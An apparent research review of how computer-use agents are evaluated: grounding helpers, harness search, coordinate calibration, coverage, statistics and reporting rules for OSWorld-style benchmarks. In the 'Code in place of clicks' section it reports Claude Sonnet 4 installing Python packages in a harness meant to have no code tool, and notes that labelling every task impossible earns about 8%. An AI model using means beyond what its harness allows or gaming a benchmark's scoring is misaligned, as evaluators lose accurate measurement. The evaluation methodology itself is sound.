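A model that can't give exact coordinates may still be able to say which part of the screen contains the target. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator*, use this ability in a method called GMS, which combines a general model (the "scanner") with a small grounding model (the "locator"):

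1. The harness divides the screenshot into a 3 by 3 grid. The scanner scores each cell from 0 to 100 for how relevant it is to the instruction, and the harness keeps the best cells.
2. The harness divides those cells again until one side is shorter than about 600 pixels. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the first cells are 640 by 360, so one division is enough.
3. The locator proposes a point in each remaining region.
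4. The harness cuts out a square of 125 by 125 pixels around each point, and the scanner judges whether it contains the target.
5. The scanner picks the best square. The harness enlarges it five times and draws a 5 by 5 grid on it, then a 3 by 3 grid inside the cell that the scanner chooses.
6. The locator also gives a point in the enlarged square, and the scanner decides between that point and the center of its own cell.

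The last two grids divide the square into cells about 8 pixels wide (125 / 15). The scanner can specify a point to within about 4 pixels in each direction by naming a cell instead of writing a coordinate.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.0% alone and the grounding model OS-Atlas-4B scored 3.7%, but together in GMS they scored 35.7%. The original UGround rose from 16.5% to 45.4% with the same scanner. Small targets become much larger in the crops, and the scanner can reject a bad guess before the harness clicks. But GMS needs several requests to both models for each click, and if the scanner discards the target's cell at the start, later steps can't recover it.

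Other systems make several attempts at a whole task. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) introduces one of these, Agent S3, the successor to Agent S2. The system turns each attempt into a short account of the agent's actions and their effects, and a judge model compares the accounts and picks the best (*Surfer 2*, 2025). *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* reports that choosing among ten attempts raised GPT-5's success rate on OSWorld from 62.6% to 69.9%, and GPT-5 mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. With a different judging method, GPT-5 mini reached only 50.4%, so extra attempts help little without a good way to choose among them.

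This selection can hide bad pointing, because the judge can discard the attempts in which a misplaced click ruined the task. It also requires ten copies of the computer in the same starting state. That is easy in a benchmark but hard in ordinary use, because the first attempt may already have sent an email.

### The maker's own tool

Using the maker's computer-use tool often means switching to a model with additional training, not just prompting the old one differently. GPT-4o completed 5.03% of OSWorld tasks from plain screenshots in 15 steps. According to Agashe and colleagues, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which builds on GPT-4o's vision, completed 19.7% in 15 steps and 32.6% in 50.

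A model can complete more tasks in another harness than with its maker's own tool. In the Agent S2 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's tool completed 15.5% of the tasks in 15 steps and 26.0% in 50. As the planner in Agent S2, it completed 27.0% and 34.5%. Better pointing may explain part of the difference, but Agent S2 also revised its plan after each subgoal and drew on web knowledge and experience from earlier tasks.

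Current models depend much less on such help. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with no accessibility tree and no separate channel for running code.

### Code in place of clicks

An agent can often avoid pointing by writing a program. If a user wants every blank cell in a spreadsheet to take the value of the cell above it, the agent can use Python to open the file, fill the cells in a loop and save the result. It then doesn't have to find and fill the cells on the screen with the mouse and keyboard. Agent S3 can call a coding agent for bulk edits and file changes of this kind.

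Epoch AI, a research organization, examined how much of OSWorld an agent can do this way. One researcher classified all 361 tasks in a recent version, and another checked a random sample. They found that about 15% of the tasks (roughly 54) need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. In another 30% (about 108), the agent can replace much of the intended GUI use with terminal commands and Python scripts.

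These shares are estimates, and tasks in the larger group may still require some clicking. But the shares mean that an agent that points badly could score over 40% if it coded well enough. OSWorld checks only the final state, so it gives full credit for a spreadsheet edited by a script. Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the leaderboard than agents that used only the GUI.

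Removing the code tool doesn't fully prevent an agent from using code. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for handling spreadsheets during a task, even though its harness had no code tool. An agent that can open a terminal on the screen can type commands into it, so a leaderboard entry marked "no coding action" may still include work done with code.

About 8% of the tasks are also impossible by design, and the right response is to say so. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, more than the 5.03% GPT-4o scored from plain screenshots in the original tests.

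Whether a benchmark should let models act through code depends on what it is for. To measure only screen use, a researcher has to block other ways of acting. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, does this by converting every agent's commands into one fixed set of actions. The harness rejects any command that would leave the program under test or bypass the screen, and it never runs code that the model wrote. Agents can still identify their targets in different ways, such as by describing an element or giving coordinates.

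### Searching for a better harness

The other methods rely on a person to decide what help the model needs. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, automate this decision. Their system changes the harness but not the model, and Claude Sonnet 5 does the analysis and the editing. It works in rounds:

1. The agent tries each of 80 "search" tasks three times.
2. An analyst compares failed and successful attempts, using the screenshots before and after each action.
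3. A second process groups problems that occur in at least two tasks.
4. An engineer edits the harness and writes down how the agent's behavior should change.
5. The new harness runs on the search tasks and on 80 validation tasks. The system keeps the edit only if neither score falls, at least one rises, and the agent's behavior changes as predicted.

In one task, the agent had to rename a Chrome profile to "Thomas". The name appeared in the field in all three attempts, but in two the agent declared the task finished while the field was still in editing mode, and failed. In the successful attempt, it clicked outside the field before declaring the task finished. This kind of problem could easily be missed in a record of only the agent's text and actions. Without screenshots, the search improved the open model Qwen3-VL-32B by only 1.52 points, versus 10.16 for the full method.

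The table gives success rates on 201 test tasks that the system didn't use during the search. All agents had 15 steps per task.

| Model | Original harness | Final harness | Gain on test tasks | Gain on search tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 28.79 | 34.84 | 6.05 | 10.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 43.02 | 53.18 | 10.16 | 15.18 |
| OpenCUA-32B (open) | 32.82 | 34.31 | 1.49 | 6.29 |
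| OpenCUA-72B (open) | 41.25 | 44.18 | 2.93 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.42 | 72.63 | 6.20 | 7.35 |
| GPT-5 | 56.35 | 61.86 | 5.51 | 13.75 |

Every model improved on the test tasks, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Every model gained more on the search tasks, so some edits suited those tasks in particular. Gemini 3.1 Pro's headline result of 79.14%, with 100 steps, covers all 361 tasks, including the 160 the system used to choose its edits, so the test results are a better guide to what to expect on new tasks.

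The edits also helped on another benchmark, Windows Agent Arena. Yang and colleagues changed only what the new platform required, and GPT-5's final harness had a success rate of 64.75%, compared with 50.88% for the original.

Few of the edits concerned pointing. For the Qwen models, Gemini and GPT-5, the edits often moved repetitive work from the screen to code. Others made the agent save its work or check that a task was finished. One edit to GPT-5's harness made it request coordinates again after a failed click, but some coordinate errors remained. When an agent clicked the wrong object and the click appeared to work, the harness often could not detect the error.

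### Whose ability the score reflects

When another model does the pointing, the score measures both models together, and the closed model may not have contributed most of it. In MMBench-GUI's results, GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 26.6% of the tasks, but UI-TARS completed 23.0% by itself. Similarly, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 27.0% of OSWorld in 15 steps, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO, the open model that did most of its pointing, completed 22.7% alone.

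The planner matters more in Agent S3, which uses UI-TARS-1.5-7B to point by default. On its own, that model completed 25.4% of OSWorld-Verified in 100 steps, while Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed 62.6%. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini lowered the score by 12.8 points. These results are good evidence that GPT-5 is the better planner in this system, but they don't show how well either model points. The coding agent may also account for part of the difference.

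A grounding model can even make a model that points well less accurate. GUI-HARVEST used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to point for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7% by itself, while an earlier UI-TARS model of the same size scored 35.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro might therefore have done better with its own coordinates, but the published runs don't test this.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves to the model | Where it breaks | Whose ability the score reflects |
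|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding model | A second model trained to point | Planning and describing the target | Vague descriptions, unfamiliar icons | Both models |
| Text | Page code or an accessibility tree | Planning and choosing or calculating from a list | Missing or unnamed elements, very long lists | The model's planning and reading, plus the quality of the list |
| Zooming and grids | Several requests per click, sometimes a second model | Finding the right region and checking guesses | An early choice of the wrong region | The model with its search procedure, plus any second model |
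| Several whole attempts | Identical copies of the task and a judge | The whole task | Actions that can't be undone, a poor judge | The agent and the judge |
| Maker's own tool | A model trained for computer use | Planning and pointing | Targets it can't locate, a harness that misreads its coordinates | Mostly the model, including its pointing |
| Code | A terminal, scripts or application tools | Planning and programming | Work that exists only on the screen | The model's coding as much as its screen use |
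| Harness search | Many test runs and a model that edits code | Whatever the final harness doesn't do | Errors that leave no visible sign, tasks unlike those in the search | The model and a harness fitted to it |

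## What should an evaluator run and report?

The right interface depends on what the score is for. To estimate the most a model could do, an evaluator should use the strongest interface available. To compare models, the evaluator should test them under the same conditions, and to predict how well a product will work, they should use the interface customers will have. In each case, the evaluator also has to check the harness before the main run.

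### Match the interface to the purpose

A safety team may want to know whether a model could take over a bank's website without human help. A low score is reassuring only if nobody could easily raise it. METR therefore advises evaluators to use the best-performing version of the harness, and either to run several versions or to explain why the chosen one should do best. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it.

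Under-elicitation, or getting less out of a model than it can do, is dangerous here because a developer might release the model without the safeguards it needs. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research finding that better elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In ComponentBench, a safety team that tested GPT-5 mini only with coordinates would have found little more than half of what the model could do with Browser-Use.

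AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different skills and resources. For a GUI agent, an evaluator could give one estimate for an attacker who downloads a ready-made harness and another for an attacker who can write a custom parser for the target website.

Under-elicitation distorts a comparison most when it affects some models more than others. If a harness lowers every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but lowering only one model's score by that much can change the ranking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), advises evaluators to always score answers the same way, but to choose how far to standardize prompts and settings based on the evaluation's purpose. The guide formally excludes agents, though it notes that many of its practices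 apply to them.

To predict how an agent will perform in ordinary use, the evaluator should test it with the product's interface, screen size, step limit and permissions. If the product reads page text but the test provides only screenshots, the company may reject a useful tool. A parser tuned by hand for the test pages can lead the company to adopt a tool that isn't useful.

### Calibrate the coordinates

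A harness has to read each model's coordinates correctly before any other result means much. Shi and colleagues used dots at known positions to check this, and they fixed the rule for reading each model's answers before scoring. An evaluator can do the same with a few dots away from the center, in an image of the benchmark's size and with the reasoning setting that the main test will use. The answers on each axis should then fit a line:

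*x*(answer) = *a* × *x*(true) + *b*

Suppose a model answers 152 and 1289 for dots at x = 200 and x = 1700 on a 1920-pixel-wide screen. The slope *a* is (1289 − 152) / (1700 − 200) ≈ 0.758, which matches 1456/1920, so the model is answering in the pixels of a screenshot that its service shrank to 1456 pixels wide. If it were answering on a grid from 0 to 1000, the slope would be 0.521. A constant offset *b* suggests that the harness cropped the left side of the screenshot or added a border there. If the x answers follow the dots' y positions, the model writes its coordinates in the opposite order. Widely scattered answers may come from imprecise aim, which no conversion can fix, or from a mixture of two conventions, in which case they will cluster along two lines.

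Guessing the scale from ordinary test items is riskier. *GUI-Primitives* reports that GPT-5 answered (662, 541) for a target whose box ran from (1774, 1586) to (2113, 1618) in a 3840 by 2160 image, and infers that OpenAI's service had shrunk the image to 1024 pixels on one side. But multiplying the answer by 3840/1024 gives (2483, 2029), hundreds of pixels outside the box, while a factor of about 2.95 would put the point inside it. GPT-5 may also have missed the target, so this item can't establish the scale.

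Their software now shrinks each image to at most 1,500 pixels on its longer side, records the scaling factor, and uses it to convert the answer back to the original scale. This solution doesn't depend on the guess. For OpenAI's models, they also repeat a request with the shrunken image to check that the service isn't shrinking it again. Shrinking loses detail. The target in the example is 32 pixels tall in the original and would be about 12 in the smaller copy.

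If the answers are already saved, an evaluator can score them under two readings without running the model again. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) does this for Qwen3.5 models that had to draw boxes on medical images. The score is the average overlap with the correct box, out of 100.

| Model | Read as pixels | Read on a 0 to 1000 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, thinking off | 1.55 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking off | 1.04 | 13.05 |
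| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking off | 2.64 | 13.30 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, thinking on | 4.52 | 4.55 |

The wrong convention explains much of the near-zero scores in the first three rows but almost none of the score in the last. Even the corrected scores are far below the 75 to 77 that the paper's own trained models reach, so these Qwen models really were bad at the task. The correction mattered more in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a test of software that detects malicious instructions in images. When every box was read as pixels, the overlap fell below 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for almost every model, and all of them appeared unable to locate the attacks. Reading each model's boxes in its own convention changed that conclusion.

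Benchmark builders disagree about whether to correct for models' different coordinate conventions. *MedSPOT* converts each model's coordinates to a common scale. *PointerBench* (2026), a test of fine-grained clicking, gives all the leading models the same prompt, asks for pixels, and scores the unmodified answers. It separately analyzes models that consistently use another convention. This approach makes sense for a developer who will send the model's coordinates directly to the mouse, but the main score then combines pointing accuracy with compliance with the requested format. Conversion is better for measuring pointing alone, provided that the evaluator chooses the conversion rule before looking at the scores.

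Evaluators have to do the calibration before running a task benchmark, because a misread click changes the screen and everything the agent does afterwards, and rescoring can't undo that.

### Measure coverage and choose an interface

To measure coverage, an evaluator can have people do some development tasks and record each element they need. The evaluator then checks whether each of those elements has a mark and whether clicking where the harness would click operates it. Counting all the elements on the screen would be easier but less useful, because a page with a hundred marked links and one unmarked Save button would look almost perfect.

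If 190 of 200 needed targets have usable marks, coverage is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The evaluator should also report coverage for each program, since the missing marks may cluster in a few of them.

The next step is to try several interfaces on development tasks without looking at the final test tasks. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

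Those shares suit large question sets better than agent benchmarks. A quarter of OSWorld's 369 tasks is 92, and a 50% score on 92 tasks has a standard error of 5.2 points. Using 69 tasks for development and 300 for the final score would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, so it is reasonable to depart from them. An evaluator could also develop on a different benchmark with similar software.

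For the final comparison, the evaluator should run every model with at least one common interface and with its native one. The evaluator should also give each model the same amount of tuning. If the evaluator spends a week on one model's prompt and an hour on another's, the scores partly measure that difference in effort.

Evaluators can also tune the harness too closely to the development tasks. METR treats a much higher score on those tasks than on the test tasks as a warning of this. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

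### Classify the failures

An evaluator can't learn what to fix from a success rate, so someone has to read the failed runs. Four categories of failure cover most of what matters for the interface.

| Failure | What the run shows | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The intended action was wrong | Count it against the model |
| Selection | The intended action was right, but the model chose the wrong number or point | Count it, and check whether another interface avoids it |
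| Coverage | The target had no usable mark | Count it, but report it separately |
| Parsing | The harness rejected or misread a usable answer | Repair the harness and run again |

Parsing errors are spurious failures in METR's terms. Missing marks are harder to classify, but METR discusses a similar case, in which a browsing tool doesn't display an important part of a page. METR treats this apparent bug as a tradeoff if fixing it would mean adding logic for that particular page, because such fixes can fit the test without improving the tool elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should improve the parser on development tasks and then leave any missing marks in the final test as failures.

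METR lets evaluators fix a spurious failure during the final test and rerun the task, or even count it as a success. This is reasonable for estimating the most a model can do. When comparing models, though, rerunning only the failed tasks gives a model a second chance, so it is fairer to fix the harness and rerun all the tasks for every model.

Repeated runs can also help diagnose failures. In one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in each of three runs, which the paper attributes to a systematic failure rather than chance. A missing mark or misread coordinate would produce the same pattern, so tasks that fail in every run are a good place to start looking for these errors.

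### How much could be luck?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks it could have included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a 50% success rate on 369 tasks is √(0.25 / 369) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 45% to 55%. If two such scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance.

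A standard error that treats tasks as independent is too small if the tasks come in related groups, such as ComponentBench's 30 tasks for each type of control. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions share passages.

Trying several interfaces and reporting the best score inflates the result. Suppose four interfaces are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The highest of the four scores will be, on average, 1.03 standard deviations, or about 2.7 points, too high.

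The errors are only partly independent when all four interfaces are tested on the same tasks, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all four scores. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of the variance comes from chance in individual attempts. Picking the best of four would then inflate the score by about 2.2 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against making this kind of selection after seeing the results. An evaluator can avoid it by choosing the interface on development tasks and reporting a new run on the test tasks.

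Comparing results task by task gives a more precise answer than comparing two totals. Suppose a model completes 200 of 369 tasks with marks and 180 with coordinates, a difference of 5.4 points. The totals alone give a 95% interval from about −2 to +13 points, so marks might not help at all. But the results for individual tasks might look like this:

| | Succeeds with coordinates | Fails with coordinates |
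|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with marks | 160 | 40 |
| Fails with marks | 20 | 149 |

The 309 tasks with the same result under both interfaces don't favor either one. Only the other 60 do, and they favor marks by 40 to 20. If *b* tasks succeed only with marks and *c* only with coordinates, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The standard error here is 2.1 points instead of 3.7, and the interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the split had been 90 to 70, with the same totals of 200 and 180, the standard error would have been 3.4 points and the result inconclusive. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the totals, which is a good reason to publish the result of every task.

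### Repeat the runs

An agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues studied the same problem on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). Given ten attempts per task, Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but every time on only about 36%. The table gives results from a separate experiment with three attempts per task.

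| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

If GPT-5's chance of success were 57.6% on every task, it would complete only 19% of them three times in a row (0.576³). The actual figure is much higher because on many tasks it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. This consistency is also why comparing results task by task works so well.

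Which number to report depends on the purpose. The share of tasks with at least one success suits a safety evaluation, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. The share of tasks with no failures is more relevant to a user who hands over a monthly report and wants it right every time. The average over several runs is usually best for comparing models. In Miller's example, four runs per task would lower the standard error on 369 tasks from 2.6 to 1.8 points. No number of runs would lower it below 1.5, because the tasks are a sample.

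Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also made cosmetic changes to the screen that didn't affect the tasks. Claude's average fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, and the number of tasks it completed every time fell by 20. GPT-5's smaller drop could have been due to chance, and Kimi's score hardly changed. Marks also change how the screen looks, so a small drop in score with marks may partly reflect an unfamiliar image rather than trouble choosing numbers.

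Task wording mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring scripts check, GPT-5's average rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. So some apparent planning failures were reasonable readings of vague instructions. METR counts ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task, which an evaluator should fix before attributing failures to the model.

### OS-Omni's protocol and an objection

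*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) sets out one of the clearest recent rules for reporting marks. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 300 long tasks on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. In the main test, every model works from plain screenshots because they are available on every platform.

A run with marks is optional. Shen and colleagues treat it as an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to find out what that part does. If a model fails a task without marks but succeeds with them, it probably had trouble locating the target. If it fails both times, poor planning is a more likely cause, provided that the target had a mark. Because marks can also draw a model toward the wrong elements, results with marks belong in a separate table from results with plain screenshots, accessibility trees, or both.

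For each model and platform, the protocol asks for:

- the benchmark version and number of tasks
- the success rate
- the rate of invalid runs, such as those that a crashed service or scoring script ruined
- the average number of steps in successful runs
- the timeout rate
- the observation mode and action mode
- the file of settings for the run

This list is good, but it omits some things that can change a score obtained with marks. An evaluator should also report the source of the marks, their coverage, any text list supplied with them, each model's coordinate convention and image size, the number of runs, and the number of interfaces tried.

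The averaging method also affects which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 68.5% to 66.1% when each platform counts equally, but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks, 201 to 200. Claude's lead comes from a group of 12 tasks that use both a phone and a desktop, which counts as much in that average as each group of 48 tasks.

The main objection to OS-Omni's approach is that a standard interface can understate some models' abilities. All nine models were told to use the coordinates of the current screenshot, and on desktops they wrote Python commands that take pixels. Qwen 3.8 Max completed 6.3% of the Linux tasks and the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B completed none, while another open model, GLM-5.3, completed 68.8%. A mismatch between the Qwen models and the pixel-based interface is a plausible explanation, because a different Qwen3.8 model did far worse with a pixel-based interface than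 with a grid-based one in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

The coordinate format may have affected the Qwen models' scores. Qwen 3.8 27B solved only four tasks, three of them on iOS, where the prompt asks for positions as fractions of the screen. Even the best model completed just 41.7% of the iOS tasks. But three tasks are very little evidence, and Qwen 3.8 Max did best on Android, where the prompt asks for pixels. The models may instead have been too weak for such long tasks.

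Calibration dots could help separate these explanations. OS-Omni also has a structured action format that accepts fractions of the screen on every platform, so an evaluator could retest the Qwen models with it without building a new harness. The standard result would still be useful to someone who plans to use the standard interface, but the second run is worth doing before claiming that one model is better at operating a computer.

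### A checklist for reading a score

- What did the model receive, including any text list, and how did it name its targets?
- Did the models share an interface, or did each use its native one?
- Did the evaluators check each model's coordinates against known positions?
- Where did the marks come from, and how many of the needed targets had one?
- How many interfaces did the evaluators try for each model, and did they choose on separate tasks?
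- How many tasks and runs are behind the score, and is the gap larger than its margin of error?
- How did the evaluators count invalid replies and crashed runs?
- If a score is close to zero, did anyone read the failed runs?
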